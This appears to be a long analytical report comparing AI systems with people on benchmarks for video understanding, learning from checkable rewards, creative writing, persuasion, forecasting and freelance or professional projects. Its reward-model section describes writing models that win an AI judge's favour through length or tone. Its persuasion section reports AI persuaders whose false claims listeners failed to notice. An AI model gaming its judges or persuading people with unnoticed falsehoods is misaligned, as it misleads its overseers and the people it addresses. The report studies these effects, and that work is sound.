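Shuffling a video's frames tests whether a model uses their order only if the task depends on that order. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that models recognise emotions in video about equally well when the frames are shuffled, and calls this definitive evidence that one of them ignores order. But a person could often recognise anger from a single frame, so the test also needs human scores on the shuffled videos. A model may also recover the order from the timestamps that some systems include with each frame, so *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) shuffles the frames and timestamps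 separately.

TimeBlind avoids these problems. Each of its 600 items has two videos that show the same things but differ in timing, such as a girl speeding up and a girl slowing down. Each pair comes with two questions, and the right answer to each question is different for the two videos. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, which guessing would achieve 6.3% of the time. GPT-5 scored 46.3% with the frames in order, 3.0% with them shuffled, 4.5% with a single frame and 1.5% with no video. The last three scores are below chance because a model that can't tell the videos apart tends to give the same answer for both.

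Training can raise scores on such tests. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained to notice changes in timing scored 58.1%, compared with 44.9% for GPT-5.1, and that both scores collapsed when the frames were not in the correct order. On other benchmarks, a gain after training may be unrelated to time, so *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) recommends repeating the shuffled and no-frame tests after training.

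### Order, layout and physical expectation

The table compares people with leading models on several tests, in per cent. For VSI-Bench and EscherVerse it gives the best commercial model in one comparison, and models trained specially for such tasks may score higher:

| Test | What it mainly requires | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeBlind | Order, speed and force | 98.2 | 56.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
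| VSI-Bench | The layout of rooms | 79.2 | 55.0 (GPT-5) |
| EscherVerse | Physical events and people's intentions | 90.6 | 57.3 (best commercial model) |
| IntPhys 2, withheld answers | What objects can and can't do | 92.4 | 56.4 (V-JEPA 2) |
| Video-Index | Hard questions from 76 benchmarks | 55.0 | 79.3 (GPT-6 Astra) |

VSI-Bench is the closest of these to an architect's work. According to *ViSRA* (2026), it has over 5,000 questions about videos that someone filmed while walking through indoor spaces. The average score is misleading, because a model could match the human average by estimating sizes extremely well and still be unable to judge directions. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports the scores by type of question. People are poor at estimating the size of a room in metres, and GPT-5 beat them by 47.5% to 45.9%. But when asked in which direction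 one object lies from another, people scored 95.8% and GPT-5 scored 48.7%, barely more than the 47.9% for always choosing the most common answer.

Other models average higher than GPT-5 on VSI-Bench. *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports that a small model built for spatial tasks beat both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a newer method raises an open model's score to 61.4% without extra training. The same paper lists Gemini 3 Pro at 60.9% on ReVSI, a related benchmark.

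EscherVerse uses clips of real scenes. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) reports the mean score of 11 people as its human figure. Even the lowest-scoring person got 84.8%, 27 points above the best commercial model.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested models' physical expectations with videos from a game engine. Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible without the brick and impossible with it, so a model has to relate the ball's movement to the obstacle. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and no model scored far above that.

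The history of this benchmark shows that a high score may generalise poorly. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, matched or beat people on the first IntPhys. Bordes and colleagues list its score on that simpler benchmark as 98.3%, but it scored 53.8% on the more realistic scenes of IntPhys 2.

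### A test that models win

The last row of the table is the best evidence so far that AI can surpass people at understanding video. For Video-Index, Song and colleagues started with about 505,000 questions, removed those solvable by simple shortcuts, and kept 840 of the hardest. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3%, while human volunteers scored 55.0%. Without the video, the model scored only 18.7%, so it could not have reached 79.3% from the questions alone.

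The human scores for the four groups of questions are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 questions per group, or 100 in all. If so, luck would move the human average by about ten points either way, too little to explain Astra's lead. But the models may not all have answered the same questions. Tools raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 19.8 points on matched questions, while its published averages with and without tools differ by only 13.8 points.

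Astra is also much newer than the models in the other rows, which could be part of the reason only this row favours AI. But much of the difference must come from the questions and the people, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.7% on Video-Index, level with the volunteers, while its close predecessor Gemini 3 Pro scored little more than half as much as people on TimeBlind. The volunteers scored only 40% on reasoning and knowledge, where a specialist might have done better. The selection of questions may also have favoured models, because Claude Opus 5 checked the proposed answers against the frames. If it rejected answers that a person could see were correct, the benchmark lost some questions on which people have an advantage.

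Astra and the other leading agents could also extract frames from the video, enlarge them and return to earlier moments. That is a sensible way to examine a recording, and an employer would allow it, but it doesn't show that the agents could keep up with an event as it happened. Song and colleagues also left out benchmarks that need sound, so Astra's score doesn't measure how well it understands audio.

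### Making a video and understanding one

Video generators can produce convincing scenes of water, crowds and breaking glass, but this is not enough to show that they understand what they draw. A generator needs to produce only one plausible outcome, so its output doesn't test whether it can work out what actually happened in a video, as a viewer has to.

IntPhys 2 includes a limited test of whether a model that can generate video can also recognise impossible events. One of the models tested was Cosmos-Predict1, which the chip company Nvidia built to generate video. Bordes and colleagues measured its *surprise*, meaning how far each video departed from its predictions. If a model has learned that objects are solid, its surprise should be higher when a ball passes through a brick. Cosmos scored 49.4%, no better than chance. On the simpler scenes of the first IntPhys, it had scored 85.4%,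 below V-JEPA, which predicts abstract features of a video and doesn't generate images. So a model can generate video without being able to recognise impossible events in realistic scenes, and it doesn't need that ability to recognise them in simple ones.

This is only one early generator. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that the measure assumes a model with the right physical expectations will be less surprised by possible events than by impossible ones. But moving shadows or an awkward camera angle could also surprise a model and mask the effect of the brick.

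*VGI-Bench* (2026) tests whether video generators can solve visual problems, such as mazes, by making a video of the solution. On one group of medium-difficulty tasks, the best of ten generators scored 56.4 out of 100 and the worst 15.3. Generators must both complete the task and do it correctly to score well, so a good-looking video of the wrong route earns little. A low score doesn't necessarily show that a generator failed to understand the problem, because it might find the route but fail to draw it.

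In *VisPhyWorld* (2026), models watch a video and write a program that recreates it. Qwen3-VL-Plus matched the movement most closely by one measure, but its scenes scored low overall for looking and behaving like the original. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest overall, though its scenes still had errors in motion and contact. A more direct experiment would stop a video partway through and ask the same model to generate the next five seconds and to describe what will happen. If the model succeeded at both tasks on the same videos and failed at both on the others, the two abilities would probably share a source.

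### Watching something for the first time

The quickest way to get useful evidence would be to run today's frontier models on TimeBlind and the withheld part of IntPhys 2. If Astra scored 95% on both, most of the gaps in the table would be out of date. TimeBlind's videos and questions are public, so models may have trained on them, and results on new pairs made the same way would be better evidence.

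A much stronger test would use events like the hearing. Suppose a model and 50 people watch the same 30 live events once, with sound, and nobody can pause or go back. (The numbers are invented.) The events happen after the model's training ends and include some unfamiliar ones, such as a local sport or a meeting about an unusual building. Other people, who are also watching, make up 20 questions per event as it unfolds. They ask some immediately and others an hour later:

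- Who gave way when two people spoke at once?
- Did the chairman sound convinced?
- Which wall was he pointing at?
- Would the model of the building have fallen if nobody had caught it?

Doing as well as the median viewer on each kind of question would be very strong evidence that the model understands audio and video as well as people do. A good overall average would be weaker evidence, since a model could make up for missing the tone of voice by remembering every number. The testers should repeat some events without sound and others without pictures. If people's answers about tone got much worse without sound and the model's didn't, the model was probably guessing from the context. The 600 questions would be less informative than 600 unrelated ones, because a model that misunderstands an event early may get most of the questions about it wrong.

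Public hearings, lessons and sales calls now often take place on video, so they fall within Musk's "anything digital". If frontier models are still far behind ordinary viewers at following such events in new tests late in 2027, his forecast will have failed for much of the work that people do by talking to each other, even if the models are excellent at searching a year of security footage.

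## Does training on checkable answers improve work that has no answer key?

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from training on problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics and code. Other work has no answer key. An architect who has followed a public hearing closely, for example, still has to decide what to change in her design, and she can't look up the right answer. If training on checkable problems also improves judgement and taste, we can infer a lot about AI's progress in other work from its progress in mathematics and code. Otherwise, AI could keep improving in those two fields for years while hardly getting better at writing novels or designing buildings.

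### How a model learns from a checker

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks repeats four steps. The model attempts a problem, usually writing out its reasoning first. A program checks the final answer against the correct one, or runs the model's code through tests. The program then turns the result into a number, the *reward*. *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives a simple rule in which a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. Finally, the training software updates the model to make outputs that earned a high reward more likely.

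The size of each update depends on how far an attempt's reward is from the average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, earning 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and two succeed. The average reward is −0.5, so each success is 1.5 above average and each failure is 0.5 below it. The software therefore raises the probability of each successful attempt three times as strongly as it lowers the probability of each failed one. If all eight attempts had the same result, the model would learn nothing, because none would differ from the average. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem, so it can discover its own methods, such as checking a result a second way.

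Training on checkable answers takes many attempts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 61,000 attempts each, in roughly three hours on eight graphics processors. At five minutes per attempt, a person would have needed about 5,100 hours to mark one model's attempts, or two and a half years of full-time work. Mathematics and code suit the method because a computer can mark answers almost for free, problems are plentiful, and a wrong answer seldom passes a well-made check.

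### Rewards for work without an answer key

Developers can instead ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and a standard formula links the scores to the choices:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point lead in the reward model's score means a 73% chance that a person would prefer that answer. The language model then trains on these scores, often with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour, because the reward model may be unreliable for answers far from that behaviour.

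A reward model learns whatever made people choose, including things they would not defend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers pick the more original of two stories 55% of the time and the more polished one 70% of the time. By the formula, originality is worth 0.2 points and polish 0.85, so training favours polish about four times as strongly. People may also be unable to see the fault that matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated whoever had just tried to persuade them. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with feeling they had learned a lot. Training a reward model on such ratings would do little to make it score true claims above false ones.

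A *rubric* is a list of criteria, ideally written by an expert for the specific task. An AI model checks the work against each criterion, and the weighted total is the reward. The subtitle of *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) refers to a "generation-verification gap", the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. Rubrics should work best where an expert can list the serious mistakes in advance, as in much of medicine. A rubric for a house might require a window in every bedroom and a kitchen near the dining table. A model could meet every criterion and still design a house that nobody wants, because the reward leaves out whatever the architect knows but can't put into words.

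An AI judge can also compare whole pieces of work. *Writing-Zero* trains a judge to criticise two pieces of creative writing before choosing between them, then uses its choices to reward a second model that writes. This is much cheaper than paying readers, but if the judge favours long answers or a confident tone, some of the writing model's thousands of attempts will probably win for that reason, and training will reinforce those traits. If a similar judge also marks the final test, the score will rise even if human readers would notice no improvement. Researchers can compare a judge's choices with people's, as they have for freelance projects, but good agreement before training doesn't guarantee good agreement afterwards.

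According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), training for open-ended writing without a reliable check usually produces fluent but low-quality text, now widely known as "AI slop". The paper describes an attempt to learn a reward that recognises expert writing.

### Does the skill carry over?

Some people think that training on hard problems teaches a model general habits, such as trying alternatives and noticing mistakes, which should also improve its essays and business plans. They predict that a model trained only on mathematics will get better at open-ended work, and keep getting better with more mathematics. Others think that training strengthens only what the answer check can detect. They predict that the quality of open-ended work will level off while mathematics scores keep rising, until someone rewards that quality directly.

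Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* uses the disagreement to distinguish a slow scenario for AI from a fast one. In the slow scenario, gains stay limited to self-contained tasks with clear right or wrong answers. Julius Simonelli, who read a draft, asked how anyone could know that models weren't improving at other tasks when performance on them is so hard to measure. Because of this difficulty, a lack of measured gains is weak evidence for the slow scenario.

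Yin and colleagues tested the transfer directly. They trained copies of a small open model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. The model had not yet had any training in conversation. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers to open-ended requests with those of an older model. The table gives the share of correct answers in mathematics and the share of comparisons won on two conversation benchmarks, in per cent:

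| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, with a checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, with a reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many subjects, with a checker | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many subjects, with a reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

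Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers greatly improved the model's conversation. On both benchmarks, it produced about two thirds of the gain in log-odds that training on conversation did. Learning to answer in a suitable form could explain some of this gain but is unlikely to explain most of it, because a copy of the model trained to imitate 5,000 sample conversations won only 2.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

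The best evidence for the opposing view is that more checkable training didn't help. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, yet its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 30.3%. Its training procedure was different, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that the transfer levels off early.

Skill also carried over from conversation to mathematics. The copy trained on conversation was given no correct answers, yet it did about as well in mathematics as the copy trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may encode something about correctness.

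The experiment has limits that matter for frontier models. The main model has only four billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training changes, and larger models may transfer more. The requests were ordinary chat, which is very different from a task like designing a school. No person judged the answers, and both the reward model and the judge reflect human preferences, so conversation training resembled practice for the test. Length and formatting don't explain the result, because conversation training still led mathematics training by 77.0% to 62.8% on Arena-Hard after Yin and colleagues corrected for them.

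Developers can train models directly on open-ended work instead of relying on transfer from checkable answers. When Yin and colleagues trained a copy of a model on half mathematics and half conversation, using one reward model for both, it scored 78.6% in mathematics and had a 54.0% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The speed of progress in open-ended work may therefore depend more on whether anyone can build a reward that tracks real quality than on how far reasoning carries over.

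### Creative writing and readers who disagree

In a fair test of creative writing, skilled readers would compare pairs of stories without knowing who wrote them. In *Writing-Zero*, a model judges the writing, so a rising reward doesn't show whether a novelist or an editor would also think it had improved.

Human readers bring a different problem, because they often disagree with one another. Suppose two skilled readers choose the same story 60% of the time, when tossing coins would make them agree 50% of the time. (The 60% is invented.) If one story in each pair is really better, and each reader independently picks it with probability q, then

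q² + (1 − q)² = 0.6

which gives q ≈ 0.72. A writer who was better every single time would win only 72% of the votes. If readers agreed 52% of the time, the same writer would win just 60%. A model that wins 55% of the votes might therefore be slightly better than its human rivals on average, or better in most pairs, depending on how well the readers agree. Disagreement also harms training, since with q at 0.72 more than a quarter of the choices that a reward model learns from are wrong.

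If readers disagree because they read carelessly, asking more of them will help. With q at 0.72, a majority of nine independent readers would pick the better story about 93% of the time. But readers may also want different things. If half love spare prose and half find it cold, asking a thousand readers will measure the split precisely but won't produce a winner. It would then be meaningless to say that AI had surpassed human novelists in general, though it might have done so for one kind of reader.

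The test should therefore include pairs in which both writers are human. If an acclaimed novelist beats competent professionals in 65% of votes, and the model also gets 65% against the same professionals, the model has matched the novelist for that panel. The testers should show readers some pairs twice to measure how often they make the same choice. They should also ask readers to guess which stories the model wrote, because a reader who recognises its style may vote against it. All the writers need the same brief, and no editor should pick the best of many drafts by the model.

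The test has to be large to rule out luck. About 400 independent votes give a margin of error of five percentage points, but votes on the same story aren't independent, so the test needs many stories as well as many readers. Some readers should also get ten stories by each writer, since a model might write one good story and then repeat it with different names. A novel would be a harder test because the plot has to stay coherent for 300 pages.

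### Persuasion, where the listener's mind is the measure

Researchers can measure whether an argument changed someone's mind without agreeing on what makes an argument good. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100, then had them chat by text with an AI model or a person, without telling them which. Afterwards they asked again and compared the change with that of people who had chatted with a model about something neutral.

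| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for cash prizes. Of these debaters, 43 were coached by practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

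In the last study, AI also raised more real money than human canvassers did. People could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

This is strong evidence that AI can beat experts at something without an answer key. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, because the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89%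 of the differences in persuasive effect, and counting only accurate claims predicted the effect less well. A campaign can use AI without those limits, so the unrestricted result is the right one for judging whether AI could replace canvassers. The restricted result is also impressive, because AI still matched elite debaters.

The researchers had also told the AI which strategy to use, based on earlier experiments, so the test didn't show that it could have chosen a good one. The result doesn't settle the dispute about transfer either, because companies train commercial models on human preferences as well as on checkable problems.

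Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, they found no remaining effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers, so the study didn't test speech, high stakes or trust built over years. An architect trying to win over a planning committee may depend on all three. It also didn't include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might do better than debaters.

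### Forecasting, where the answer comes later

Forecasting may require judgement, but it has an answer key, because a program can score each forecast once the outcome is known. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that developers can also give a system a snapshot of old information, score its forecasts, change its instructions and run it again, which no human forecaster can do. Success at forecasting may therefore come from practice with known answers, which makes it weaker evidence of transfer than success at writing would be.

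On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest, for the first time. Others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The scoring rewarded staying closest to the truth for longest, which should favour a program that can revise its forecasts at any hour. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and that a four-month contest can't test forecasts over years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens such wins to "exhibition results".

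ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap this large would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, though the institute claims only that parity is likely. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the different questions asked over the two years since.

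Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also suggests that AI systems may copy the market. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

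Dominus (2026) checked the scores against those prices. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than they would have by repeating the price they were given, and none clearly beat that price after he corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either, so these questions are a poor test of either group's judgement.

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, with new human forecasts that the AI bots can't see. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions, each over three days, and could discuss them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their forecasts into one. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability for it.

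The bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer average of −0.26, a difference that was far from statistically significant. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead in this series to support its side, but the 2026 results no longer support that argument. Still, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer. AI has roughly matched a team of professionals on short-term questions, but the best human forecasters may still be ahead of any one system.

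AI forecasts are also far cheaper and faster. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. That speed may also explain much of AI's accuracy. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but that forecasting needs less judgement than its author used to think. People often rely on judgement because they don't have time to look up how similar cases turned out, and AI can look up nearly all of them.

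### Choosing what to work on

Choosing a research question or a strategy depends on what would happen under each option, but only one gets tried. A practice that decides to specialise in schools never learns how it would have done with hospitals. The closest equivalent in forecasting is a conditional question, such as how a change of government would affect the stock market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts at the institute, who are preparing a new benchmark, think AI has since improved but still trails the best superforecasters.

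METR came closer to testing whether models can choose useful research when its staff reviewed the models' designs for new AI tests and found none useful. To interpret this result, we need to know how often the same judges approve colleagues' ideas. If they rejected 90% of people's proposals, ten model proposals of the same quality would all be rejected about 35% of the time.

A better design would mix a hundred proposals from researchers with a hundred from models and hide who wrote them. Experts would rate them all, but a high rating might only mean that a proposal sounded important. So the organisers would choose some from each group at random, give every project the same money and staff, and have other experts judge the results without knowing where the ideas came from. This would measure how well each group chooses questions, separately from the ability to carry out the research. Most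 worthwhile projects take a year or more, so a trial that began now might not produce results before the end of 2027.

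## Can AI agents complete whole professional projects?

Most professional jobs end with something a client can inspect, such as a set of plans or a tax return. Researchers can therefore give an agent the same brief as a professional and compare the results. Three large benchmarks are built on this idea. The best agents at first scored 47.6%, 2.5% and 24.0% on them, so any one of these scores alone would have given a misleading picture of what agents could do.

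### Experts compare two pieces of work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, contains 1,320 tasks that professionals created from their own work. They came from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy and had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product, which might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

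For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, spending over an hour on each comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. The experts rated its work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time.

That is slightly worse than parity, because ties count in the model's favour. If 10% of comparisons were ties (an invented figure), a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 55%. The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and apply the formula for readers who disagree about stories, each expert would pick the better piece about 82% of the time, so even a model whose work was always better would score no higher than that. The experts may also sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred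 to itself by name.

Many of the models' failures were easy to fix. OpenAI's GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of its PDFs. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check its work carefully, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

A more serious limitation of the tasks is that each request contains all the context a model needs, and the model gets one attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request gave less context. They also left out work that depends on talking to people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, so a model could match the experts on every GDPval task and still be unable to do a large part of some of these jobs.

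A model can be useful well before it matches experts. Suppose an expert spends one hour checking a model's work and seven hours redoing it if it isn't good enough. With a 47.6% success rate, she spends 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours on average, a third less than if she did everything herself. That is a good reason to use the model, but the saving depends on her ability to recognise bad work.

The 47.6% figure is from October 2025, and newer rankings don't update it. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* runs newer models on the same 220 tasks and rates them by comparing pairs of answers. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a rating of 1890, but that rating is relative to other models and doesn't measure how often it would beat a professional.

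### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 finished projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project (mean 28.9), and the median cost was $200 (mean $633).

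An agent gets the client's brief and input files. Three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects where a majority of reviewers judge the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

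The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Those six were cheap, worth $1,720 out of a total of about $144,000. Across all agents, reviewers found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house might look different in each view. Agents did best at audio editing, logos, reports and interactive charts.

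Reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, which Mazeika and colleagues call highly reliable, but agreement will be high whenever nearly every project fails. Two reviewers who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The high agreement is therefore weak evidence of how consistently reviewers judge work that is nearly good enough, which is where most disputes will arise as agents improve.

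The score a human would get is also unclear. A second freelancer given the same brief would probably do worse than the original in some cases, especially if the sellers had chosen to offer work they were proud of. If competent freelancers matched the original 70% of the time, an agent would reach human level at 70%, not 100%. Researchers could measure the human score by commissioning every project again, for about $144,000 at the original prices.

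The choice of projects could bias the result either way. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end software development because reviewers couldn't easily evaluate it on their web platform. Agents are probably better at that work than at animation. They also excluded tutoring and project management, which require dealing with people.

### Projects that a program can mark

The benchmark Agents' Last Exam was designed to test forecasts that agents would outperform people at almost all jobs by 2026 or 2027, according to Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund it (*Agents’ Last Exam*). Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 experts, who contributed projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 task instances in 55 fields, though 323 were still awaiting a quality check. Some instances are the same job with different data, so there are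 fewer distinct jobs than instances.

Programs do most of the grading. They may compare a 3D model with the expert's, check figures in a spreadsheet, or run a game with fixed inputs to see whether it behaves correctly. An AI model helps only when there is no other way to grade something, usually by answering narrow yes-or-no questions about an image or video.

Sun and colleagues therefore had to reject work without a checkable result. For example, they would reject a task to design a role-playing game with monsters but accept one to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Similarly, in architecture, a program can check a 3D model made from a drawing, but not the decision about what to draw. A perfect score would show that agents can carry out difficult professional instructions in 55 fields, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can decide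 what is worth making.

Sun and colleagues also argue that a field tends to progress faster once it has a widely used test whose results can be checked automatically. If so, the benchmark may speed up the progress it measures, and its scores could rise faster than agents' ability to do the parts of these jobs that it leaves out.

The best agent in the original tests, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. It completed none of the 38 hardest tasks, where it earned an average of 11.2% in partial credit. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of the failures of another agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code, to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that it mainly lacked specialist knowledge. Graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the tasks, but agents often tried to use scripts instead.

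Newer models do much better. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 34.2% on what appear to be the same public tasks. Its *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists higher scores on a revised set of 122 tasks, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9% and Astra at 42.6%. Astra scored about eight points higher on the revised set than on the old one, so the fair comparison is between the earlier 24.0% and Opus's 38.2%. Part of that rise may come from contamination, because the tasks are public.

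The three benchmarks compare as follows:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks in 44 occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories | Projects in 55 fields |
| Human time | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average | Often days or weeks |
| Judges | Experts who don't know whose work is whose | Three reviewers acting as the client | Mostly programs |
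| Success | At least as good as the expert's work | Acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's | Passes every check |
| Best early score | 47.6% | 2.5% | 24.0% |
| Best later score on the same tasks | No win rate against people | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Better models can't explain the gap between 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, because the two came out in the same month. GDPval's tasks are shorter and involve more documents and spreadsheets. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as work that many professions share, such as writing and administration. An architect might find that an agent writes her planning statement as well as she does but can't produce drawings she would send to a client.

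Agents also fall well short on specialist tests. Surge AI gave agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files in total. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, met at least 95% of the marking criteria in only 10.8% of attempts, and Astra did so in 4.8%. On Snorkel AI's own benchmarks, the best scores are 46.0% for legal work and 27.8% for manufacturing decisions. Neither company's listing gives a human score. Both companies sell data for improving models, so they benefit from tests on which models score poorly.

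### From 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months

The Remote Labor Index, which the research non-profit Center for AI Safety runs with Scale AI, shows the most striking trend. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached an automation rate of 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, while the previous record was 4.2%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Human Progress's copy of the announcement both give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Center may have revised the figure later, but the difference is less than one project.

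The test setup has changed along with the models. Agents now run in their developers' harnesses on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They have up to 24 hours for each project and can use a powerful graphics processor. A second agent reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first keeps revising it until the reviewer approves it or the budget runs out. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. The limit is now $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

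These changes give a better picture of what agents can do, but they make it harder to tell how much the models improved. The published results don't include an older model in the new setup. Running Opus 4.6, the previous leader, with the new tools and a $150 limit would show how much of the rise came from the setup.

If Fable 5 spent the full $150 allowed under the higher limit on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950 ($150/0.158), excluding the cost of checking the work. The average freelancer's price is $633. Many projects finish under the limit, so the true cost per accepted project is lower than $950, but it is still well above the price per attempt because the agent fails about five times out of six.

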